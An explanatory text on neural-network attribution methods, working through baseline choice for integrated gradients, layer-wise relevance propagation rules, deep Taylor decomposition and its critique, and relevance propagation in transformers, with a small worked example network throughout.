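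Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel shifted the network's output furthest toward the new digit. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was not common in this network. Gradients do fail under saturation, but how often it occurs depends on the network and the data.

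### The same prediction from different baselines

Every method in this section needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine which inputs appear to matter. In the small network, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give f = 0. At (1, 1), h₁ and h₂ are both 2 and cancel. The total to divide among the inputs is therefore 4 with either baseline.

From (0, 0) to (1, 2), the line passes through the points (α, 2α). The sums entering the ReLUs are 3α and α, so both neurons stay active and the gradient is (−4, 4) throughout. The inputs have moved by 1 and 2, which gives

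IG₁ = 1·(−4) = −4 and IG₂ = 2·4 = 8

From (1, 1), the line passes through (1, 1 + α). The sums are 2 + α and 2 − α, so again both neurons stay active and the gradient is (−4, 4). But x₁ has not moved:

IG₁ = 0·(−4) = 0 and IG₂ = 1·4 = 4

The reference from the DeepLIFT example, (−1, 1), is a third baseline with f = 0. On the line from this baseline to the input, h₂ is off for the first 80% of the way, and the gradient is (2, 2). For the remaining 20%, h₂ is on and the gradient is (−4, 4).

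| Baseline | f at the baseline | Average gradient | Distance moved | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (−4, 4) | (1, 2) | (−4, 8) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (−4, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | (0.8, 2.4) | (2, 1) | (1.6, 2.4) |

Depending on the baseline, x₁ counts against the prediction, has no effect on it or supports it. All three results are correct because each describes the change from a different baseline. The statement "x₁ lowered the output" is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline, as in "x₁ lowered the output compared with (0, 0)".

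A neutral output is therefore not enough to justify a baseline. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of networks that look for patterns in molecules, nevertheless justifies its all-zero baseline by the fact that every network predicts "no pattern" there. All three baselines in the table would pass that test. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) places the baseline on the decision boundary, but acknowledges that different neutral baselines can lead to very different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues also require the baseline to contain no signal, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the map would show traces of the microscope.

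### What counts as absent

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black baseline to represent the absence of signal. Black pixels then always score zero, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. The same happens under gradient × input when zero stands for black. A white baseline would let a killer whale's black back show up on the map but hide its white patches. The average colour of the training images hides only pixels of that colour, and a blurred copy of the photograph hides areas that were already smooth. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), examine such alternatives for image classifiers and conclude that each makes its own assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

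Text has no equivalent of a black image. A language network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the token's score is the sum of the scores of these numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No token has this embedding, so the network never receives it as input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with numbers close to zero, with all zeros as the limit. For translation, their baseline zeroes the embeddings of all tokens except the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

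Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, traced how tokens influence one another inside single layers of BERT, a language network. They compared the zero embedding with a real token's embedding as baselines. Using the token whose output they were explaining as the baseline for all the others made the scores for the parts of a layer agree best with the scores for the whole layer. But that token then equals its own baseline and, like the black pixel, scores zero by construction, so they had to estimate its score separately.

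In other fields, a sensible reference may come from the subject matter. For networks that read DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence. Choosing a reference is harder for climate and weather models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that a "null" state of the climate or weather is ambiguous and that the average state may never occur. It suggests using the usual conditions for the day or a reference forecast, depending on the aim of the explanation.

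### Attempts to settle the choice

Many remedies replace the single baseline with a collection. Expected gradients draws baselines at random from the training data and averages the integrated gradients over them. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores in the same way. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, the scores then sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, and they approximate Shapley values in which an "absent" input takes its value from a randomly drawn example. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but it also hides how much the scores differ between baselines. In the table, the scores for the three baselines average to (−0.8, 4.8), which suggests that x₁ slightly lowers the output, although the separate scores for x₁ were −4, 0 and 1.6. The result also still depends on which collection is chosen. *Local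 Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the relevance of unimportant background in images.

Other methods use a single baseline chosen to fit the question. For microscope slides with tumours, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes the baseline from slides without them. It rejects the dataset average because the average tends to favour the more common class. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) objects that a healthy sample may also differ from the patient's in structure and intensity, so the map includes differences unrelated to the disease. It instead alters the patient's own data to look normal, creating a counterfactual baseline, and reports more accurate scores on its medical datasets. These baselines suit medical questions because a doctor would want to compare the patient with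 the same patient in good health. They also require a second model or dataset, whose faults can affect the map.

*FRInGe* (2026) sets the reference in the space of the network's predictions, so nobody has to pick an image by hand. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use neither a baseline nor a backward pass. They compare the probability of a language model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. They get the second probability by averaging over the whole vocabulary, weighting each candidate token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. Like a baseline, this average defines what it means for a token to be absent, in this case that its identity is unknown.

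None of this work has produced a standard baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which studies networks that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, runs integrated gradients twice, once with a zero signal as the baseline and once with random noise, to check whether the scores stay similar.

The choice of baseline also matters for real photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a measure that is higher when deleting or inserting a method's top-ranked pixels has a strong effect on the output. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method replaces the straight line with a path from coarse structure to fine detail, and its scores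 differed by only 0.03 across the three baselines.

Using such a test to choose a baseline already requires a baseline, because a deleted pixel has to be replaced with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, which method scores best depends on this replacement. If deleted pixels are set to zero, gradient × input and integrated gradients get the best possible score. If they are replaced with random noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do.

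## How does layer-wise relevance propagation share out a prediction?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the target score itself, not its change from a baseline as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do, so it needs no second input. It starts with the whole score at the output, shares it among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, set conditions that the shares must meet but did not fix a single formula. They proposed several, and others have added more. On the small network, x₁ supports the prediction under some of these formulas and counts against it under others.

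### Messages and conservation

Every neuron j has a relevance Rⱼ, and at the output this is the target score f(x). Each neuron passes relevance to the neurons that feed it, along the connections of the forward pass but in the opposite direction. Bach and colleagues call the amount that goes from neuron j to its input i a message, R(i←j), and they require two things of the messages:

Σᵢ R(i←j) = Rⱼ

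Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j)

By the first equation, a neuron passes on exactly the relevance it has. By the second, a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from above. Every message leaves one layer and arrives in the next, so the total is the same in all of them:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

This property is conservation. It corresponds to completeness with a baseline whose output is zero.

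These conditions involve no derivatives, so LRP also works on classifiers that have no usable gradient. Bach and colleagues tried it on a bag-of-words classifier, which describes an image by how well its small patches match a fixed vocabulary of typical patches. One step ranks the matches, and its output jumps when two of them swap places. They used a Taylor approximation for the classifier's last step and LRP for the others. The training images were tiles of 102 × 102 pixels, with labels that recorded only whether a tile contained a polygon, not where it was. For the test, they cut a larger picture into overlapping tiles and averaged the tiles' relevance maps. Pixels near polygons got positive scores, pixels near circles got weakly negative scores, and empty areas got scores close to zero. This is only one artificial picture, but its correct answer is known.

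### The basic rule

The simplest rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, or the input value in the lowest layer. Its contribution to neuron j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ, and the neuron's sum is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. The message is then

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In the small network at (1, 2), the output 4 is the sum of 6 from h₁ and −2 from h₂. The basic rule therefore gives h₁ a relevance of 6/4 · 4 = 6 and h₂ a relevance of −2/4 · 4 = −2. The sum at h₁ is 3, with 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The sum at h₂ is 1, with 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, so its relevance of −2 splits into 3·(−2) = −6 for x₁ and (−2)·(−2) = 4 for x₂.

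R₁ = 2 − 6 = −4

R₂ = 4 + 4 = 8

The last message, from h₂ to x₂, has the opposite sign to the relevance of h₂. This happens whenever an input's contribution to a neuron has the opposite sign to that neuron's sum. Here x₂ reduces h₂, and h₂ reduces the output, so x₂ gets a positive share.

A bias is part of the sum zⱼ but receives no message, so conservation holds only approximately in a network with biases. If a neuron with relevance 4 has contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1, its inputs get 2 and 1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. A negative bias has the opposite effect. If the same neuron has contributions of 3 and 2 and a bias of −1, its inputs get 3 and 2, 1 more in total than the neuron had. When the total must be exact, Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs, as they do in a linear model.

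### Rules that change the proportions

When large contributions almost cancel, zⱼ is small and the messages can become huge. Suppose contributions of 100 and −99 leave a sum of 1, and the neuron's relevance is also 1. The basic rule then sends out 100 and −99. The ε rule adds a small positive constant to the denominator:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

(If zⱼ is negative, the rule subtracts ε instead.) With ε = 1, the two messages shrink to 50 and −49.5, whereas a neuron whose sum is 100 would lose only about 1% of its relevance. The ε rule therefore reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose inputs are weak or nearly cancel, and leaves the others almost unchanged. The stabiliser ε absorbs the rest of the relevance, and if ε is very large, almost none reaches the input.

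In the small network, ε = 1 is large compared with sums of 1 to 4, so its effect is easy to see. The output passes 6/5 · 4 = 4.8 to h₁ and −2/5 · 4 = −1.6 to h₂. The denominators below are 4 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, which gives

R₁ = 1/4 · 4.8 + 3/2 · (−1.6) = −1.2

R₂ = 2/4 · 4.8 + (−2)/2 · (−1.6) = 4.0

The scores add up to 2.8, and the stabiliser has absorbed the other 1.2.

Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed the γ rule, which favours positive contributions without discarding negative ones. It increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ and leaves negative weights as they are. Without biases, and with w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, the message is

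R(i←j) = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γ·wᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γ·wₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 1, the contributions to the output change from 6 and −2 to 12 and −2. Their sum is 10, so h₁ gets 4.8 and h₂ gets −0.8. The contributions to h₁ double to 2 and 4, which leaves their proportions unchanged. The contributions to h₂ become 6 and −2, with a sum of 4. The first input receives 1.6 from h₁ and −1.2 from h₂, a total of 0.4. The second receives 3.2 from h₁ and 0.4 from h₂, a total of 3.6.

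The αβ rule handles the two signs separately. Let zⱼ⁺ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of its negative ones, each with the bias included if it has that sign. In the version of Bach and colleagues,

R(i←j) = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel in a denominator, so the rule needs no stabiliser to keep the messages small. Biases still absorb their share of the relevance. Both fractions are positive, since the second divides one negative number by another, so a positive β gives opposing inputs the same sign as supporting ones. With α = β = ½, h₂ would get a relevance of +2 although it lowers the output. Marking opposing inputs as negative requires a negative β, such as β = −1 with α = 2. Later texts, including *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), put the minus sign into the formula and write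 α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2 and β = 1. The rest of this section uses the later notation.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions. In the small network, h₁ receives all the relevance, 4, and h₂ receives none, so the inputs receive 4/3 and 8/3.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the scores for the small network don't add up to its prediction. The output passes 8 to h₁ and −4 to h₂, which correctly sum to 4. But h₁ has no negative contributions to balance the doubled positive ones, so it passes on 16 instead of 8. The final scores are (−2.67, 14.67), which sum to 12, three times the prediction. The αβ rule conserves relevance only at neurons with contributions of both signs, unless β is zero or the software treats the other neurons as a special case.

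| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | −4 | 8 | 4 |
| ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Positive contributions only | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | −2.67 | 14.67 | 12 |

### What conservation leaves open

Three of the rules in the table conserve relevance exactly, but for the same network and prediction they give x₁ scores of −4, 0.4 and 1.33. Under the γ rule, the user's choice of γ determines the sign of x₁'s score, which is negative for γ below 2/3, zero at 2/3 and positive above it.

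Bach and colleagues say that conservation alone does not make a division unique or necessarily meaningful, and their counterexample with the terms 6 and −2 shows this for one layer. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two maps that conserve relevance perfectly but are useless. One gives every pixel the same share of the output, and the other gives everything to the first pixel. For the small network these maps would be (2, 2) and (4, 0), and neither way of dividing the output uses the weights.

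Bach and colleagues propose a further condition that can rule out such maps. When a neuron's sum and relevance are both positive, an input with a larger contribution must not get a smaller message. This excludes (4, 0), because x₂ contributes more to h₁ than x₁ does. All the rules in the table satisfy the condition but still disagree about the sign of x₁'s relevance. The condition constrains only the order of the messages at each neuron, while that sign depends on whether x₁'s positive message from h₁ is larger in size than its negative message from h₂.

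A negative LRP score counts as evidence against the prediction only as defined by the propagation rule that produced it. If the scores add up to the output being explained, this confirms at most that the software lost no relevance between the output and the input.

### The basic rule and the gradient

The basic rule's scores, −4 and 8, are the same as those of gradient × input. This is true of any ReLU network. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of f with respect to that activation:

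Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

At the output this holds, because the activation is f and its derivative with respect to itself is 1. To move down one layer, one inserts the expression into the basic rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

For an active neuron, aⱼ equals zⱼ, so the two cancel. An inactive neuron has aⱼ = 0 and drops out of the sum. What remains is

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ, summed over the active neurons j

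By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂aᵢ, so the formula also holds in the lower layer, and in each layer below it down to the input, where it becomes xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The equality holds with biases too, as long as zⱼ includes them. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) credit *Not Just a Black Box* with first observing this, and Ancona and colleagues are among those who later confirmed it.

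With the basic rule alone, LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network, so it shares that method's weaknesses. It also has an implicit baseline of zero, since its scores for a bias-free network equal those of integrated gradients from zero. The same cancellation limits the risk of huge messages, because under this rule a neuron with a small sum also has a small relevance.

The other rules depart from the gradient, but software can compute most of them in nearly the same way. Under the ε rule, the derivation above still works, except that aⱼ and the denominator no longer cancel. The backward pass multiplies by

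aⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

where ordinary backpropagation would multiply by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for an active neuron. With ε = 1, this factor is 4/5 at the output, 3/4 at h₁ and 1/2 at h₂. Backpropagation with these factors gives the modified gradient:

x₁: 4/5 · (2 · 3/4 · 1 − 2 · 1/2 · 3) = −1.2

x₂: 4/5 · (2 · 3/4 · 1 + 2 · 1/2 · 1) = 2.0

Multiplying by the inputs 1 and 2 produces −1.2 and 4.0, as before. DeepLIFT makes a similar replacement, with slopes measured from its reference.

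The γ rule also changes the weights. At each layer, the program computes the neurons' sums with the changed weights, divides each neuron's relevance by its sum, passes the quotients back through the changed weights and multiplies the result by the activations of the layer below. Computing the whole map takes about as long as computing a gradient. Ancona and colleagues rewrote several methods as modified gradients, though *Playing the Network Backward* notes that this form does not cover the αβ rule.

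Pooling layers need their own rule. Bach and colleagues treat max-pooling as the limit of a generalised average and derive that the largest value receives all the relevance. Montavon and colleagues instead divide the relevance in proportion to the activations. If the pooled values are 3 and 1, the larger value receives all the relevance under the first rule and three quarters of it under the second.

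### Different rules at different depths

LRP users rarely apply one rule throughout a deep network. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* combines the basic rule near the output with the ε rule in the middle and the γ rule in the lower layers. Near the output, some contributions support a class and others count against it, and the basic rule keeps both kinds. A rule that passes on only positive contributions would lose much of the difference between classes. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that many modified backward rules produce maps that do not depend on the later layers' parameters. In the middle of the network, many small contributions partly cancel, and the ε rule removes some of this noise. In the lower layers, the γ rule spreads relevance over a whole feature, such as an edge, whereas the basic rule would pick out scattered pixels with relevance scores of opposite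 signs.

The lowest layer is a special case because its inputs are pixel values, which may be negative or zero for reasons that have nothing to do with the content of the picture. Montavon and colleagues designed the zᴮ rule for values between a lowest value l and a highest value h. It replaces the contribution xᵢ·wᵢⱼ by

xᵢ·wᵢⱼ − l·wᵢⱼ⁺ − h·wᵢⱼ⁻

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. If the weight is positive, this equals the weight times the pixel's distance from the lowest value. If the weight is negative, a pixel scores more the further it lies below the highest value. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance from a neuron that responds to darkness, which gradient × input rules out when black is zero.

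Sixt and Landgraf find the reasons for such combinations vague. They note that the 2019 overview ultimately advises users to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. This is sensible for designing a display, but asking people cannot show which rule describes the network, because they might find (−4, 8) and (1.33, 2.67) equally easy to read.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues tried to derive the rules from a mathematical principle. Their starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and gradient at some other point x̃:

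f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σₚ ∂f/∂xₚ(x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

Expanding around a root point, a point x̃ where f(x̃) = 0, removes the first term, and each remaining term can serve as the score of one pixel. A good root point for a picture of a building would be the same picture with only the building blurred, so that the difference x − x̃ contains just the building.

For a whole network, such a point is hard to find. The search is slow and may fail, and the nearest root may differ from the photograph by an amount that nobody can see. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion for each neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below and looks for a point where this function is zero. For one ReLU neuron the search is easy. One moves from the actual input in some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero, and the expansion at that point gives

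Rᵢ = wᵢvᵢ / (Σₖ wₖvₖ) · Rⱼ

Each direction produces a propagation rule. The neuron h₂ = max(0, 3·x₁ − x₂) has the value 1 at the input (1, 2), and the rules divide this 1 as follows:

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| γ = 1 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| z⁺ | (1, 0) | (0.67, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| w² | (3, −1) | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

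The w² rule takes the shortest path to a root, which runs along the weight vector, and divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In every row, 3·x₁ − x₂ is zero at the root point and the shares add up to 1. Each root point acts as a baseline for one neuron, so the method still requires a choice of baseline, now for every neuron.

Montavon and colleagues choose the root according to which values a layer's inputs can take. If the inputs can be any number, they use the nearest root and get the w² rule. After a ReLU, activations cannot be negative, so the nearest root may not be a possible activation, as with (−0.5, 0.5) for h₁. They then search only among non-negative points and get the z⁺ rule. For pixels with a fixed range, they get the zᴮ rule. The z⁺ rule is a special case of the αβ rule, and the zᴮ rule resembles the ε rule in adding terms to the denominator. Bach and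 colleagues had chosen their formulas largely by rule of thumb, and the theory seemed to justify them.

The derivation assumes an output that is never negative and biases that are zero or negative. It is also meant to produce maps without negative scores, and Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that such maps assume a model without contradictory evidence. The small network does contain contradictory evidence, which reaches h₂ from x₁, and the z⁺ rule at the output removes it.

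Extending the method beyond one hidden layer requires knowing how a neuron's relevance depends on the activations below it. Montavon and colleagues propose two approaches. The first trains an additional small model to predict the relevance. The second, which they call training-free, assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive factor that stays roughly constant. The second approach requires the z⁺ rule in every layer except the lowest.

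Montavon and colleagues tested the trained and training-free versions of their method on images of two handwritten digits side by side, where a network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to one from 4 to 9. Both versions assigned most of the relevance to the digit to be detected, and their maps were of similar quality. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network lost much of the relevance, while the training-free version conserved all of it. But conservation is built into the rules, so this result shows only that the approximation works as designed. On photographs, the training-free version highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and the wheels of a motorbike, but for overlapping sheep and a scooter in a busy street, it assigned much of the relevance to the background. Montavon and colleagues suspect that these pictures were difficult for the network as well as the method.

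### The trouble with the root points

Sixt and Landgraf examined the theory because authors had begun to cite it as a reason to trust LRP. Their first objection is that the root point can be too far from the input. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if both points lie in the same linear region, where the same neurons are active. Otherwise the gradient at the root point may bear little relation to the gradient at the input, and the error has no bound. They prove that splitting the expansion into layers does not enlarge this region. But the rules determine each root point from a single neuron, without ensuring that it lies inside the region.

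The difficulty appears even in the small network, where h₂ switches off on the way from (1, 2) to the nearest root of h₁ at (−0.5, 0.5). The assumption that relevance is a constant multiple of activation also fails. If the output uses the z⁺ rule, h₁ receives the whole prediction, so its relevance is 2·h₁ − 2·h₂. This is 4 at (1, 2), or 1.33 times the activation of h₁, and 8 at (1, 3), or twice the activation.

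Sixt and Landgraf checked this with 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights and ten neurons per layer. For each of the basic, γ, w² and z⁺ rules, some root points had a different gradient from the input and therefore lay in another region. Some produced exactly the same output as the input did, so they could not explain that output. The network was tiny and untrained, but a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee, and deeper networks can have far more regions.

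Their second objection would stand even if every root point lay in the right region. Deep Taylor decomposition differentiates the relevance of the layer above, and that relevance depends on the root points chosen there. If these points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the recursion collapses into

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input, the noisy quantity that the method was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the formula acquires another term for how they move. The theory places no restriction on that term, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any scores whatever. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the borders between regions, but then each layer adds another order of derivatives, whose behaviour nobody understands.

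The critique applies to the theoretical justification, and only experiments can show whether a particular rule gives useful maps. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory and recommend methods with simpler motivations, such as deleting information from the input. One later line of work tries to repair it by learning suitable root points with gradient descent instead of using a fixed rule, but researchers still have to choose what to optimise.

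### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* offers a foundation without root points, describing a backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output toward the input. Each position consists of a neuron and the player whose turn it is. After a move along a positive weight, the same player moves again, while a move along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. At each neuron, the player may stop or continue. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the players continue at active neurons and stop at all others.

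In the version of the game that yields the gradient, the next neuron is chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of the network weights. Each play also has a weight, which is multiplied at every step by the sum of those absolute values. An input's score is the total weight of the plays that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the second player's turn.

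For the small network, the first player starts at the output, where the weights 2 and −2 give a multiplier of 4. Half of the plays go to h₁ and remain on the first player's turn, and half go to h₂ and pass the turn to the second player. At h₁ the multiplier is 2 and each input is equally likely, so x₁ and x₂ each receive 4 · ½ · 2 · ½ = 2 on the first player's turn. At h₂ the multiplier is 4. Three quarters of the plays there reach x₁ on the second player's turn, which subtracts 4 · ½ · 4 · ¾ = 6 from x₁'s score. The other quarter cross the negative weight to x₂ and return the turn to the first player, which adds 4 · ½ · 4 · ¼ = 2 to x₂'s score.

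x₁: 2 − 6 = −4

x₂: 2 + 2 = 4

This is the gradient. After two negative weights in a row, it is the first player's turn again, just as two minus signs cancel in the chain rule.

A second version, the Routing Game, produces the αβ rule. The players themselves choose where to go, and the game rewards them for keeping their choices partly random, with the strength of the reward set by a temperature parameter τ. The probability of moving to an input is proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1, the play moves from h₁ to x₁ with probability 1/3 and to x₂ with probability 2/3, the same proportions as in the z⁺ rule. At τ = ½, the contributions are squared, giving 1 and 4, so the probabilities become 1/5 and 4/5. The stabiliser ε represents an option to end the game. With ε = 1, the play at h₁ stops with probability 1/4, and the relevance that would have travelled further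 is lost.

The theorem covers all αβ rules in ReLU networks, whereas deep Taylor decomposition had justified only the one with α = 1 and β = 0. But the game does not establish any one rule as correct. *Playing the Network Backward* concedes that the architecture does not determine which game to play, and that other games may give other insights. Choosing the game leaves the same freedom that Sixt and Landgraf found in choosing the root points, although the choice of game is at least explicit.

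Changing the game also produces new rules. The researchers tested these on 565 photographs with an image transformer, a type of network whose attention layers require additional rules. The exact αβ rule scored 0.509 on a measure of how much relevance falls inside the object's outline. A version with a lower temperature and less weight on unstable parts of the image scored 0.711, against 0.644 for the best competing method, but its settings had been chosen to match such outlines on a separate set of images. The same version did worse than the best LRP variant, 7.48 against 6.43, on a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and records the remaining class score, where lower is better. The paper warns that sharper routing can remove evidence outside the outline that the network used.

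## How do relevance rules work in a transformer?

The LRP rules described so far divide up sums in which every input has a fixed weight. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, also multiplies and divides pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. At these steps, gradient × input and the basic LRP rule can double the relevance or cancel it.

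### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates the embeddings in a series of layers. In an image, the tokens are square patches. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately with two linear steps and an activation function between them.

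In the attention block, learned weights turn each token's numbers into three new lists, called its query, key and value. To update token i, the network compares that token's query with the key of every token j. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant, which gives the match sᵢⱼ. Softmax then turns the matches into attention weights, just as it turns logits into probabilities:

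Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by attention:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·vⱼ

A block contains several attention heads, which carry out this computation in parallel with different learned weights. A residual connection then adds the block's input to their combined output, and the basic LRP rule can handle this sum. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation.

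A head with one query and two tokens can be worked out by hand if each list contains a single number. Let q = 1, with keys k₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and k₂ = 0, and values v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 10. The matches are about 1.1 and 0, and their exponentials are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75·2 + 0.25·10 = 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.

### Why attention weights are not relevance scores

A heatmap of the attention weights between tokens does not show how much each token contributes, because the contribution also depends on the token's value, which may be small or negative. In the small head, the first token gets three quarters of the attention and contributes 1.5, while the second gets one quarter and contributes 2.5. Suzuki and colleagues cite experiments in which attention weights correlated only weakly with sensitivity-based importance, and in which randomising the weights hardly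 changed a network's accuracy.

Attention weights also don't depend on the target score. A picture of a cat and a dog produces the same weights whether one wants to explain the label "cat" or the label "dog". As Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues point out in *AttnLRP* (2024), attention weights leave out the MLPs, where other researchers have found that language models store factual knowledge.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines the weights of all the layers. It averages them over the heads to get a matrix Ā for each layer, adds the identity matrix I to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

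Rₖ = (I + Ā)·Rₖ₋₁

This traces the attention back to the input tokens, but it still uses neither the values nor the target score.

### Where the older rules break

The product of two inputs, f = a·b, is 6 at a = 2 and b = 3. The derivative is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so gradient × input gives 2·3 = 6 and 3·2 = 6, for a total of 12. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that input, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6, but as shares of the output the two scores count it twice. An equal split gives 3 and 3. Shapley values from a baseline of zero give the same result, because they average over both orders of restoring the inputs, and the input restored second always adds the whole 6. Attention contains such products between queries and keys, and between attention weights and values.

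Normalisation has the opposite effect. Take y₁ = x₁/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, at the point (3, 4). The length is 5 and y₁ is 0.6. The derivatives are

∂y₁/∂x₁ = 1/5 − 3·3/125 = 0.128

∂y₁/∂x₂ = −3·4/125 = −0.096

Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero although the output is 0.6. This happens at every point, because multiplying x by a positive number c leaves y₁ unchanged:

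y₁(c·x) = y₁(x)

The right side doesn't depend on c, so the derivative of the left side with respect to c must be zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at c = 1 is

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂y₁/∂xᵢ = 0

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores. LayerNorm has the same property, apart from its learned constants and the tiny number it adds to the variance to avoid division by zero. If the variance is 1 and that number is one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through.

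If we hold the length fixed at 5, the function becomes x₁/5, and the scores are 0.6 and 0. They add up to the output, but they don't reflect that raising x₂ would lower y₁.

Softmax causes a third difficulty. When all N matches are zero, each attention weight is still 1/N, so part of the output does not come from the matches. Some early versions of LRP for transformers spread this constant part equally over the matches, and others passed each weight's relevance straight through to its match. In both cases, a match of exactly zero can receive relevance. Suppose such a match is the sum of 1 and −1 and receives a relevance of 1. With a stabiliser of one millionth in the denominator, the next step sends out messages of one million and minus one million. Achtibat and colleagues saw this in a language model answering a question about Mount Everest, where the relevance values under these two rules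 reached about 10¹⁵ in size and the maps looked like random noise.

### Relevance-weighted attention

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) keeps rollout but makes it depend on the class. The method propagates relevance from the chosen class through the network, using rules based on deep Taylor decomposition, and rescales it at each product to keep the total the same. It then combines the relevance that reaches each attention weight with the gradient of that class's score with respect to the weight, and uses the results in rollout instead of the plain attention weights.

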